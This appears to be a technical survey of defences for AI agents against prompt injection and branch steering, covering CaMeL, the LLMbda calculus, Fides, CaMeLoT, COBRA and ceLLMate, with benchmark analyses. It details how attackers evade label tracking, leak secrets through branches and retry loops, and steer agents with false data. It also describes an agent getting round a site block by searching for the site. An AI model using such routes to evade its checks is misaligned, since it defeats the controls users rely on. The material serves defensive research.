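An implicit flow is influence that passes through the choice of branch rather than through a copied value. CaMeL's STRICT mode is meant to handle implicit flows, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that labels can still miss some of them. They also describe CaMeL correctly refusing to send an email inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret bank balance. They don't name the mode, but this behaviour matches Dongol's description of STRICT.

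The gap appears when a branch changes a variable instead of calling a tool. CaMeL updates the variable's label only if the assignment runs. If the program skips the assignment, the variable keeps its clean label, even though the condition determined its value. The invoice plan could contain this flaw in four lines:

```
approve = True
if total > 500: approve = False
if approve: approve_invoice(1042)
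else: send_to_manager(1042)
```

An uncompromised planner could easily write this code. With the misleading invoice, `total` is 480, so the program skips the assignment in the second line, and `approve` keeps the value True and the clean label from the first line. The third line therefore tests a trusted value, and the policy allows the approval.

With the large honest invoice, the assignment does run, and `approve` becomes False and carries the supplier's label. So the labels mark the honest result as suspect and the attacker's result as clean.

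In Garby and colleagues' version, the same trick reveals whether a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. They trace the trick to an example Fenton published in 1974. A monitor that only follows a program as it runs can't label an assignment that never happens.

They also found a gap outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs plans inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after an error, and the labels don't cover this loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

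### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, to close such gaps. Its variables never change after they are created. An if-expression must return a value, and that value takes the condition's label whichever branch produced it. In the invoice plan, `approve` would have the supplier's label for all three invoices.

A program can change only its conversation with the language model. If it tries to add a message to a clean conversation from inside a branch whose condition is untrusted or secret, the interpreter stops it. Allowing the message and relabelling the conversation afterwards would recreate CaMeL's problem, because the conversation would stay labelled clean on runs that skipped the branch.

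The team proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run new code. Because language models answer at random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer shouldn't be able to detect, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of each result the observer can see. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish. The theorem guarantees some ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

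μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every result x.

If both programs always finish, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise, the distance between them is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. For integrity, the observer can see only the results with trusted labels. Untrusted data can still stop the program, so an attacker who only wants the task to fail may succeed.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a proof assistant, and wrote the interpreter in it too, so the theorems apply to the program that calls the model. But the guarantee depends on correct initial labels and on tools that check them. The designers also made a deliberate exception to it by letting a program *endorse* an untrusted value, which relabels it as trusted. Without this, an agent could never pay the amount on a bill that someone else wrote.

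### What the checks cost

To compare the two approaches, the team built an agent called Randori in the new language and reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Each agent tried each task three times, with no attacker present:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori, endorsement allowed | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
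| Randori, endorsement forbidden | Not tested | 26 of 48 |

Policy checks cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed nearly in half. Banking is a hard case for labels because many of its tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that the right actions depended on the data in 43.8 per cent of banking tasks and 42.9 per cent of chat tasks, but only 5 per cent of office tasks and 10 per cent of travel tasks.

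Endorsement explains part of Randori's advantage. Three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which it can't do without endorsement. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison doesn't measure the quality of the tracking alone. With 16 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points or more.

Randori also replaces CaMeL's retry loop. It first tests its plan on artificial data, where it can correct mistakes, and only then runs it on the real account. A failed attempt therefore reveals nothing about real secrets.

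Attacks on Randori succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. The team paired each task with nine injections, which gave 144 pairs, and ran every pair three times on each of three models. The benchmark's design explains much of the low success rate. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, so writing the plan first was enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs tested the labels.

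Both successful attacks came from the same pair, in which the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file's contents, so the agent paid the attacker. Garby and colleagues consider this outside the scope of any defence based on information flow, because the agent would have to recognise that the request was suspicious. It is branch steering by the wider definition, because the agent made a planned payment with arguments that the attacker chose. Forbidding endorsement stops the attack but also prevents the agent from making the payment when the file is genuine.

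A more extreme case occurred when CaMeL ran without its policy checks. Given a task to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. Two injections succeeded this way. Control-flow integrity formally held because every action was in the plan, but the attacker could choose any tool.

### One bit is enough

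Fides also checks labels before consequential actions. When its policies were switched on, none of AgentDojo's injections succeeded. But the strict rule that no untrusted data may influence such an action would also stop Fides from creating a calendar event in response to an emailed meeting request.

Costa and colleagues therefore add each value's type to its label. They rank types by how much information each can hold, from yes-or-no values to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no as grounds for an action while rejecting untrusted text. They reason that a yes or no gives the untrusted source at most one bit of influence.

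One bit can't hold a planted instruction, but it is all that an attacker needs to choose between two branches. If c(b) is the harm that branch b would do in the present situation, an attacker who controls the answer can add up to

max(c(yes), c(no)) − c(correct answer)

to the harm. For the misleading invoice, this is a $4,800 payment that the manager might have refused. More generally, a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, but the harm depends on the worst of the options.

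The exception is reasonable when every option is nearly harmless. In an example by Garby and colleagues, an agent sorts an email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply, so the worst an attacker can do is cause a wrong subject line. Garby and colleagues require the program to mark the exception with an explicit endorsement. They object that in Fides a reviewer can't tell whether an admitted value was an intended exception or a real leak. Marking the exception makes the plan easier to review, but the attacker has the same control over the value.

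Fides's perfect score doesn't cover the exception, because the evaluation left out answers restricted to fixed formats. Costa and colleagues found such answers unnecessary for most of AgentDojo's tasks.

One of their runs shows how much depends on the initial labels. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transactions' descriptions, which attackers could edit, but showed the planner the amounts and dates. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy because the amounts were labeled trusted. The team had treated a field as untrusted only if some attack in the benchmark used it. At a real bank, an attacker could control one of those amounts by paying the user an unusually large sum.

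### Comparing leaks with an agent that never obeys

Deciding in advance what an agent may reveal is difficult, because useful agents disclose private data on purpose. Dongol's *relative security* doesn't require a disclosure policy for each task. It compares what an attacker can learn from the real agent with what they can learn from the reference agent used in relative integrity.

A leak is a pair of runs with different secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, in which the attacker supplies the same content but observes different results. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever it has a leak between σ₁ and σ₂, the reference agent also has a leak between the same secrets, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker can send the reference agent different content to produce that leak.

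For example, suppose a user lets an agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that isn't a meeting request contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. The agent is still relatively secure, because a genuine request would have revealed the same calendar. It would not be relatively secure if an injection made it add a password reset code, which the plan never sends.

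Dongol's "Tagged Branch" example applies the criterion to a branch. The agent labels values in the style of CaMeL's NORMAL mode and refuses to send private ones to the attacker. Its plan has four steps:

1. Read the user's private notes, which in the simplest case contain either 1 or 0.
2. Read an email from the attacker.
3. Give both to the perception model and store its answer.
4. Send the attacker the constant 1 if the answer is 1, and the constant 0 otherwise.

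The model's answer should depend only on the email, but an instruction planted in the email can make the model answer 1 exactly when the notes contain 1. The stored answer has a private label, but the agent never sends it. The agent sends one of two public constants, and both pass the check.

| | Notes contain 1 | Notes contain 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that obeys the email | Sends 1 | Sends 0 |
| Reference agent, same email in both runs | Sends the constant that the email determines | Sends the same constant |

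The attacker learns the notes from the real agent, but no email would reveal them through the reference agent, so relative security fails. This agent would still satisfy *explicit secrecy*, Fides's formal guarantee, which covers only what an agent sends along a given path, not what the choice of path reveals. Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee because they judged that one covering both would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

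In STRICT mode, the constant would inherit the private label of the answer, and a policy could block it from being sent. Dongol leaves that mode for future work. The skipped assignment that Garby and colleagues found suggests that STRICT mode would close this channel only for some ways of writing the plan.

### False data under the same criterion

Relative security covers leaks, not attacks that only make an agent do the wrong thing. The misleading invoice reveals nothing, so it can't violate the criterion. The example would need to include a secret to test how the criterion applies to false data.

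Suppose the approval limit is a private figure, L, and the supplier receives a notice that reads either "approved" or "under review". The supplier again writes $480 in the summary of an invoice for $4,800. The perception model reads the summary correctly, and the supplier learns from the notice whether L is at least $480.

The reference agent would also read 480 from that page. Both agents run the same plan and get the same answer, so their runs are identical, and any leak in one also occurs in the other. In any plan, false content can't create a violation as long as the real perception model gives the answer the honest one would, however much money the agent moves as a result.

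Like relative integrity, relative security allows a planted instruction if an openly false summary would have had the same effect. An agent violates relative security only if an answer depends on a secret in a way that no honest answer would, as in Tagged Branch. Checking for this property can therefore detect a branch that leaks private data, but an agent can satisfy the property and still approve the wrong invoices.

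It can also miss large leaks. For any two possible limits, some invoice total exceeds one but not the other, so the reference agent's notice can differ between them. An injection that put the exact limit into the notice would therefore count as relatively secure, even though one honest invoice reveals only whether the limit is above or below a single figure. Dongol describes the same weakness with a guessing example. A stricter *uniform* version removes this weakness by fixing the reference agent's inputs before the secrets are known.

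### Checking every route through a plan

CaMeL checks each tool call when the agent reaches it. By then the agent may already have sent messages or changed files, and a check of one call can't easily express a rule about the whole plan. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues released in 2026, examines the plan before any tool runs:

1. The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL.
2. CaMeLoT converts it into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program, with arrows to the states that can follow. An if-statement has an arrow to each branch, and a loop can repeat or end.
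3. It marks each state with facts, such as which tool runs there, which tools have already run and whether an argument came from an untrusted source.
4. A program called nuXmv, a *model checker*, tests whether the developer's rules hold on every route through the states.
5. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a route that breaks it. The planner receives a description of that route and rewrites the plan.

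Developers write the rules in *computation tree logic*, a notation for statements about possible futures. AG φ means that φ holds at every point on every route. AF φ means that every route eventually reaches φ, and EF φ means that at least one route eventually does. A[φ U ψ] means that every route eventually reaches ψ and that φ holds until then.

One of the team's examples is an agent that handles security alerts and can cut a computer off from the network. A rule for it is

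AG(isolate_host → approval_requested),

which forbids isolating a computer before the agent has requested approval. Suppose an attacker can fake the importance of an alert and so choose the branch that isolates a computer. If the plan passed the check, that branch contains a request for approval too. CaMeLoT ignores the tests in if-statements and treats both outcomes as possible, which is the right assumption when an attacker controls the test. (The rule establishes only that the agent requests approval. Whether anyone grants it depends on what happens when the plan runs.)

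Checking every route therefore prevents an attacker from steering the agent into breaking a rule, but the attacker can still choose among the routes that obey the rules. In the invoice plan, approving the invoice and referring it to the manager are both legitimate, and any rule that allows the user's request has to allow both. A rule against approving an invoice without the manager's consent would make the attacker's choice harmless, but it would reject the plan the user wanted.

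A rule that permits approval only when `total` is at most 500 wouldn't help either. CaMeLoT's model leaves out the conditions, so it can't check this rule. A more detailed model could, but the check would pass because `total` is 480.

A better rule for the invoice would be

A[¬approve_invoice U payment_record_read],

which forces the planner to read the payment record before approving anything. But because the model leaves out conditions, a plan that read the record and ignored it would also pass. The developer would have to put the comparison inside the approval tool, where the planner couldn't omit it.

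The same limit affects rules that CaMeLoT derives from the user's request. For the task of changing a password after a suspicious transaction, it produces AG(get_transactions → EF update_password), meaning that after the agent has checked the transactions, some route must still lead to a password change. An attacker who fakes a suspicious transaction makes the agent take that route.

CaMeLoT works well as a check on plans in the team's tests. It could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that are unknown before the plan runs. The team also compared the two systems on the benchmark's 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the other 75.

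In the security-alert scenario, CaMeLoT rejected seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers expected this result because they had designed the seven to break rules that apply to whole plans. None of the experiments included an attacker who chose between permitted branches.

### Why screens are harder

Labels and temporal rules both work best with operations like `approve_invoice(1042)`, which have a fixed effect and a few named arguments. But a computer-use agent would approve the invoice with something like `click(640, 310)`, whose effect depends on what is on the screen.

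The coordinates come from a screenshot, which doesn't record who supplied each part of it. A cautious label would therefore list everyone who contributed to the screen, including any advertiser. A policy that accepted only trusted coordinates would stop the agent at its first click on a page with an advertisement, but one that accepted untrusted coordinates would allow the click on the fake cookie notice.

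Tracking conditions makes this worse. STRICT mode would label as untrusted everything the agent did inside a branch that depends on a model's reading of the screen, and CaMeL-NOVA's plans contain many such branches.

Temporal rules are hard to apply to computer use because CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes. Its model of a computer-use plan would include the agent's clicks, but not which of them make payments. A rule about payments would therefore have no state to apply to, and a rule requiring approval before every click would make the agent unusable. The planner could label one click "confirm payment", but the label would record only what the planner predicted would be there.

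A click has no definite effect until the software responds to it. On a website, the response is often a request to a specific address with named fields, and a policy can check the address and fields the way CaMeL checks a tool's arguments.

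## COBRA: limiting what each branch may do

Zingrillo and colleagues apply their checks to these outgoing requests. Their defence, COBRA, keeps the planner, interpreter and perception model, and adds limits to each branch of the plan. A model sets the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code blocks any web request or MCP call that exceeds them.

### Why COBRA checks requests instead of clicks

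Foerster and colleagues had concluded that defences against false data in computer use would have to be probabilistic, because clicks have no fixed meaning. They left the translation of clicks into meaningful actions to future work.

In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a way around the problem for websites. (Ilia Shumailov is an author of all three papers.) They first showed how easily an agent gets past rules about its own controls. When they blocked an agent from going directly to the discussion site Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

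Changing something on a website nearly always requires an HTTP request, the message a browser sends to a site. A request has an address, fields and a method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting. On the code-hosting site GitLab, a POST to a particular address adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or keystroke triggered it. A program that intercepts this request can block it without knowing what was on the screen.

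With the fake cookie notice, the perception model may still choose the fake button, and the agent may still click it. But the click makes the browser request a page from the attacker's site, and COBRA blocks the request if the plan doesn't allow that site.

### Building and running a plan

COBRA prepares the plan in the first three steps below and runs it in the rest.

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
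2. Ordinary code reads the program and records each branch, its alternatives, the variable that its condition tests and any sites it names. This fixes the plan's actions and branches.
3. In a second call, the planner model annotates the fixed program. It lists which sites, operations and tools each branch may use, and sets limits on the values they may receive. It still has no information from the screen.
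4. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs something from the screen, the perception model returns a value of the declared type or reports that it can't see one.
5. The interpreter tests the branch condition and passes the result to the Branch Resolution Hub, the component that tracks which limits apply. The hub fills in any values that the limits refer to, and adds the limits of the enclosing branches.
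6. Before each action, the hub checks the values that came from the perception model.
7. Two proxies, which are programs between the agent and the network, check what the agent actually sends. One handles web requests and the other handles MCP calls.

The second and third steps are separate because code can find a purchase in a plan, but a model has to estimate how much the user was willing to spend. The later checks are exact, but they enforce whatever limit the model wrote, even if it is too generous.

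The last two checks can also give different results. The hub might accept a price of $40, but if the page then sends a request with $80 in the price field, the proxy blocks it. COBRA rejects an action if a value is missing or has the wrong type, so incomplete or malformed data never expands what the agent may do.

With limits written as comments, the invoice plan might look like this:

```
open_page("invoice 1042")
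total = read_number("the invoice total")
if total <= 500:
    # may approve invoice 1042, for at most $500
    click(find("the Approve button"))
else:
    # may send invoice 1042 to the manager
    click(find("the Send to manager button"))
mark_done()
```

The original plan had a single click after both branches. Here each branch needs its own click, because the permission to approve an invoice ends with the branch that grants it.

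### The misleading invoice under COBRA

Suppose the Approve button sends a request with the invoice number and the amount payable, and the accounts system fills in the amount from its payment record. The supplier's summary again gives a false total of $480. The agent takes the first branch and clicks Approve, but the amount in the request is 4,800, which is over the limit of 500, so the proxy blocks it. Neither the agent nor the proxy has to recognise that the summary was false.

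The manager doesn't receive the invoice either, unless the planner included a step for blocked requests. The supplier can delay its own invoice this way but can't get it paid.

On another accounts system, the same button might send only the invoice number:

| Invoice | Request includes the amount | Request includes only the number |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, $480 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Misleading, $4,800 | Blocked | Allowed, and the system pays $4,800 |

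In the second case, the $500 limit has nothing to apply to, and the request differs only in the number from one for a small, legitimate invoice. COBRA could read the amount only from the screen, which is how the false total got into the plan.

ceLLMate has a partial answer. Amazon's order request doesn't include the total, so ceLLMate relies on a description of the site that says which element of the checkout page contains it. A browser extension reads that element from the DOM and stores the value, because the checkout page has gone by the time the order is sent. An accounts site could identify the payment record in the same way. To defeat the check, an advertiser would have to change that element, since displaying a similar figure elsewhere on the page would have no effect. COBRA's web proxy is a modified version of ceLLMate's, but the site descriptions in Zingrillo and colleagues' paper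 cover only what a request contains.

Reading the page also creates a timing problem. If the agent changes a quantity and places the order before the page updates, the check uses the old total. Meng and colleagues therefore slow the agent down so that each change takes effect before the next action.

### Where the limits come from

The $500 limit comes from the user. COBRA can also build a limit from something the agent reads, for example by requiring the amount sent to equal `total`. That rule would stop the misleading invoice too, since the two figures, 4,800 and 480, don't match. But if the user had only asked the agent to pay the invoice, the supplier would control both figures and could make them match.

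COBRA accepts security-critical values, such as a payment's recipient or amount, only from the user's request or from a source that the plan authorises. For example, it may accept an account number that the user typed but reject the same number if it appears only in a stranger's message. This serves some of the same purpose as provenance labels, for the few values where provenance matters most.

If the plan needs such a value and neither source can provide it, COBRA asks the user before it runs the plan. The answer counts as trusted for that request only. Once the plan is running, COBRA asks no more questions, so a web page can't prompt the agent to ask the user to "confirm" a new account number. However, the user may have to supply a value for a branch that never runs.

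The planner still has to decide which sources to authorise. If it accepts the invoice as the source of the amount, the supplier sets the amount. If it doesn't, the user has to look up the figure and type it in, which is part of what they wanted the agent to do. Endorsement in the LLMbda calculus involves the same choice.

### Limits in nested branches

Suppose the user adds that the agent may approve no more than $100 for a supplier it hasn't paid before. The planner puts this test inside the branch for small invoices, and the limits change as the agent moves through the plan:

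| Point in the plan | Largest invoice the agent may approve |
|---|---|
| Before the agent tests the total | None |
| Inside the branch for small invoices | $500 |
| Inside the inner branch for new suppliers | $100 |
| Back in the branch for small invoices | $500 |
| After the branch for small invoices | None |

Both limits apply in the inner branch, so the agent must stay within the lower one. When the agent leaves a branch, the hub restores the limits that applied before it entered.

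Permissions that end this way are most useful in plans with several unrelated stages. An agent might read salary records in one branch and post a staff notice in another. If only the first branch lets the agent open the records, a misdirected click during the second branch can't fetch them.

COBRA applies the same limits to web requests and MCP calls. Its plans can use both, for instance by trying an MCP tool first and falling back on the website if the tool fails. If the two channels had separate rules, an attacker might use one to perform an operation that COBRA had blocked on the other.

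### Limits by site and by operation

How precisely COBRA can limit web requests depends on what it knows about the site. By default, it restricts the agent to a list of hosts, the servers behind particular web domains. The list contains the domains that the user's request marks as trusted, plus common infrastructure and analytics domains chosen by whoever runs COBRA. Content the agent reads cannot add domains to the list.

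This works on any website and blocks the attacker's site behind the fake cookie notice. But it can't distinguish approving an invoice from changing a supplier's bank details if both happen on the accounts site. It also can't enforce the $500 limit, because the proxy can't identify which field contains the amount. And it wouldn't stop the altered image at drugs.com, which made the agent follow a genuine link on the site it was already using.

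Other defences based on site boundaries have similar trouble. *SPIDES* (2026) describes tests of SOPGuard, which requests approval when an agent sends data from one site to another. In one harmless task, the agent had to compare the discount on a loudspeaker listed on a deals site with its regular price on a shopping search engine, and SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. Yet this kind of rule allows an agent to copy a private recovery email address into a profile's bio field on the same site.

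COBRA needs an approved sitemap to limit individual operations. Each entry gives an operation's method, address template, named fields and description. The planner selects the operations the plan needs, and the proxy rejects everything else. For the invoice, the plan could allow `POST /invoices/{id}/approve` only when `id` is 1042 and `amount` is at most 500.

COBRA looks for a sitemap at a standard address on each site in the plan, but withholds it from the planner until the user approves it. The user has to review its descriptions as well as its technical details, because an instruction hidden in the descriptions could change the plan when the planner reads them.

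After the user approves a sitemap, COBRA computes its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If a later copy has a different hash, COBRA withholds it, notifies the user, and goes back to limiting the site by host until the user approves the new version. Even a routine sitemap update can therefore temporarily weaken the protection.

A matching hash shows that the sitemap hasn't changed since approval, but not that it was accurate or that the user understood it. Meng and colleagues' sitemap for GitLab covers 51 operations, which is a lot for an ordinary user to check, so in a company an administrator would probably check it instead.

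MCP tools are easier because their names and arguments already describe what the agent can do. COBRA also pins the approved definitions by hash and checks that each call goes to the approved server. Otherwise, a second server could offer a tool with the same name and receive the agent's calls.

### Who writes the sitemaps

Few websites publish sitemaps of this kind, so Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool called MESA to draft them. MESA visits a site, follows its links, and records the pages, forms and fields it finds. If the site requires a login, MESA can use a browser session that is already logged in. A language model then proposes a list of operations that agents are likely to need, such as searching or editing, and leaves out tracking requests and similar traffic.

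The site's owner is supposed to correct this list. MESA then writes a sitemap entry and a matching MCP tool for each operation, and ordinary code removes duplicates and checks that the entries and tools agree. The owner's review matters for security because MESA's model reads untrusted pages. Its prompts mark the pages as data, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in them.

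The researchers tested the drafts without human corrections. On WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites, the drafts contained everything needed for 18 of 26 Reddit tasks and part of it for three more. On OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with MCP tools, the drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks. Another 21 of that benchmark's Chrome tasks involve only browser settings, so MESA has no website to examine.

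The proxy blocks any request that isn't in the sitemap, so a missing operation mainly makes the agent less useful. A missing field is a security problem, because COBRA can't limit a field that isn't listed there. The coverage figures may not reveal such gaps, because they come from checking what the tasks needed. A draft could pass that check while omitting a field that matters only in an attack.

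Writing the descriptions by hand is also difficult. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for Baya, another agent that writes its program before it sees the site. One shop's documentation listed product options as optional, but the shop rejected orders for clothes without a size and colour. Some functions had no documented request, so the researchers wrote browser scripts for them. Baya's program can still branch on untrusted data, and the researchers did not try to stop attackers from exploiting this.

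Better descriptions can also make agents more useful. In the same study, an ordinary observe-and-act agent completed 55.1 per cent of tasks with a browser alone and 66.7 per cent when it could also use an API, a documented set of operations. This gives some website owners a reason to publish descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues note that others may not want to because they earn advertising revenue from human visitors.

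Some companies have begun publishing something similar through WebMCP, a proposed standard for websites to declare tools to agents. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that by August 2026 Shopify was providing ten such tools on every store built with its Liquid system, and that ChatGPT's desktop browser could use them. Shopify's checkout tool takes the shopper to the checkout page but doesn't place the order, so the declared tools still don't cover the request that spends the money.

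WebMCP doesn't quite fit COBRA's design, because COBRA's planner needs tool descriptions before the run starts, while an agent has to visit a site to find out which tools it offers (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Someone could collect and approve the descriptions in advance, as with a sitemap. By default, content embedded from another site can't register tools, which should stop an advertisement in a separate frame from adding its own.

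### One policy for the whole task

ceLLMate limits an agent's requests without a branching plan. Developers write a set of policies for each website, such as "allow a purchase if the total is at most a given amount". A language model reads the user's request, selects the policies that the task needs and fills in the amounts. The user confirms the selection, which then stays fixed while an ordinary agent carries out the task.

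Meng and colleagues tested the selection step with three models. On 149 shopping tasks, the models chose exactly the right policies 97 to 99 per cent of the time. On the 32 tasks that also required filling in values, the models got everything right on 26 to 31 tasks. Some of the errors gave the agent more permissions than it needed. The team considers writing rules from scratch much harder than choosing from a list, and COBRA's annotation step is closer to writing rules from scratch.

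To test enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project, and ceLLMate blocked all of them because the user's task didn't require those operations.

Meng and colleagues also state that ceLLMate blocks branch steering because it never relies on the screen to interpret an action. This is true when the attack steers the agent towards an operation that the policy forbids. But they acknowledge that ceLLMate doesn't track whether untrusted data influenced a request and can't prevent the misuse of permitted actions. If the policy allows purchases from both ink sellers, an attacker can still use a false "sold out" notice to redirect the order from one to the other.

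Zingrillo and colleagues argue that a single policy for the whole task leaves permissions available at the wrong time. A hostile review could divert the agent while it still holds permissions meant for another part of the task. COBRA's fixed plan prevents that diversion, and the limits set for each branch end when that branch does.

This makes little difference for the invoice. A single policy that allowed approvals of up to $500 would also block the $4,800 payment, as long as the request included the amount. Separate limits matter more when the branches need different ones, for example if the agent may approve up to $5,000 when the manager has signed the invoice and $500 otherwise. A single policy with one limit has to allow $5,000 in both branches. COBRA can allow it only in the branch for signed invoices, so an agent in the other branch can't approve $4,800 by mistake.

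A supplier who can fake the signature gets the higher limit under either design. Limits on each branch therefore help most when the attacker can manipulate one step but can't control the condition for taking the most permissive branch.

### What the attacker can still choose

Let B be the set of branches that an attacker can reach with false data, Aᵦ the requests that COBRA permits in branch b, and c(a) the harm that request a would do. The worst single request that the attacker can obtain does harm equal to

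max c(a), taken over every b in B and every a in Aᵦ.

Tighter limits make this maximum smaller, but the attacker still chooses among the outcomes they allow. In the ink order, the planner could cap both purchases at $60. The false notice would then cost the user at most $60, but the rival would still get the sale, which may be all an advertiser wants.

The formula covers only one request, but harm can add up over several. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows purchases under $50, which would let an agent buy two $49 carts. ceLLMate can count matching requests and stop after a set number. A fixed plan with a single purchase step also makes repetition less likely, but a loop that retries a failed click could still place an order twice.

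COBRA assumes an attacker who knows the system but can't read the current plan. The proxy would still block the $4,800 payment if the supplier had read the plan, because it would compare the same two numbers. Secrecy matters more for attacks within the limits, because a supplier who knew that the agent approved anything up to $500 could pad each bill to $499. But a supplier could guess that limit without much difficulty.

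## How well COBRA works and which attacks remain

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on STEER-Bench, a benchmark they built for branch steering, and on attacks from four existing benchmarks. COBRA blocked every attack in STEER-Bench and every attack from the other benchmarks that the team counted as within COBRA's scope. Both results depend heavily on how the team defined success and scope.

### STEER-Bench

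STEER-Bench has 101 tasks in nine suites, each testing one of COBRA's protections, such as the check on values in a web request. The tasks produce 199 attack cases and 138 harmless ones. The harmless cases are needed because an agent that refused to do anything would block every attack. The test pages come in four layouts so the results don't depend on where one page shows a price or a button.

An attack succeeds if the agent takes one targeted harmful action that breaks the limits in force at that point in the plan. In the misleading invoice example, a request to approve $4,800 under a $500 limit would count as a success, whatever happened next.

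The team ran each attack case twice on COBRA, once with all its protections on and once with only the targeted protection switched off. They also ran 74 cases from seven of the suites on an ordinary observe-and-act agent and on a plain dual-LLM agent, which has a fixed plan but none of COBRA's limits.

| Agent | Attack cases run | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 74 | 94.4% |
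| Plain dual-LLM agent | 74 | 89.5% |
| COBRA, targeted protection off | 199 | 87.6% |
| COBRA | 199 | 0% |

COBRA completed 134 of the 138 harmless cases (97 per cent). Some of the others failed because COBRA combines the limits of nested branches. Suppose a user lets the agent approve invoices up to $500, or up to $2,000 if the manager has signed them. If the planner puts the signature test inside a branch with the $500 limit, both limits apply there, and COBRA blocks a signed invoice for $1,500.

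### What the zero measures

The team judged all the agents by the kind of limit that COBRA enforces, so COBRA was unlikely to fail. An attack can succeed only if a forbidden action gets past COBRA's checks, which are ordinary code that compares the action with the limits. The zero is therefore more like a program passing its tests than a low error rate.

STEER-Bench measures whether COBRA contains the damage from a false observation, not whether the attacker can still choose the branch. An attack that stays within the limits, such as diverting the ink order to the rival at a permitted price, therefore doesn't count. Yet *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* introduced branch steering as this kind of attack.

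The team that built the benchmark also designed the defence, and it chose attacks that each test one of the defence's protections. Another team might have looked for attacks that no protection covers.

The runs with a protection switched off are more informative than the zero success rate. In four suites, every attack then succeeded, so those attacks could work and the missing protection had stopped them. In the other five suites, between 55 and 80 per cent succeeded, because another of COBRA's checks blocked the rest. The experiment can't show how much the targeted protection contributes in those blocked cases.

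No whole number of successes out of 74 gives exactly the 94.4 or 89.5 per cent reported for the two comparison agents. These figures match an average of the success rates in the seven suites, weighted by the number of attack cases in each suite (179 in total). The two agents differ by about five points, or roughly four of the 74 cases, which is too few to show whether a fixed plan helps against these attacks.

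### The plain agent's unplanned actions

One suite by Zingrillo and colleagues tests whether an attacker can make the agent take actions outside its plan. The plain dual-LLM agent failed 89 per cent of this suite, although control-flow integrity is supposed to rule out such actions. In a separate test by the team, the same design blocked all 51 planted instructions from an outside benchmark. They don't explain the contradiction.

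The explanation may be how the evaluation defined an action. A misdirected click is still a planned call, but it may send a web request that nobody planned. If that request counted as an unplanned action, the plain agent would fail without breaking its guarantee. The result would then reflect a real weakness of fixed plans in computer use.

The test may also have sent forbidden actions directly to the point where COBRA's proxies check them. An agent without proxies would fail such a test however good its plan was, so the 89 per cent would reflect the experiment's set-up. Until someone settles this, the overall figure of 89.5 per cent is weak evidence of how often branch steering works against a plain dual-LLM agent.

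### Attacks from four other benchmarks

The team counted an outside attack as in scope if it changed something in a web request or MCP call that COBRA's proxies could check.

| Benchmark | Attacks | In scope, all blocked | Reason for leaving out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | 30 use channels that the web proxy doesn't inspect |
| WASP | 21 | 19 | 2 differ from permitted requests only in the meaning of their text |
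| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | 13 use the same call as an honest task |
| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | 8 target other parts of the system or overlap with MCPTox |
| Total | 1,312 | 1,259 | 53 |

MCPTox supplies 96 per cent of the in-scope attacks, so the total is weak evidence of how well COBRA works on the other three benchmarks. The selection also favours COBRA, since attacks that its proxies can't detect don't count against it. However, COBRA blocked the 30 OS-Harm attacks that its proxies can't detect, because its plans contained no step that would carry them out. Of the other 23 undetectable attacks, it can't stop the two from WASP or the 13 from MCPTox.

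These benchmarks consist mostly of planted instructions. They test whether COBRA's individual protections work on attacks that other researchers wrote, but they contain little branch steering in the narrow sense, where false facts determine which branch the agent takes.

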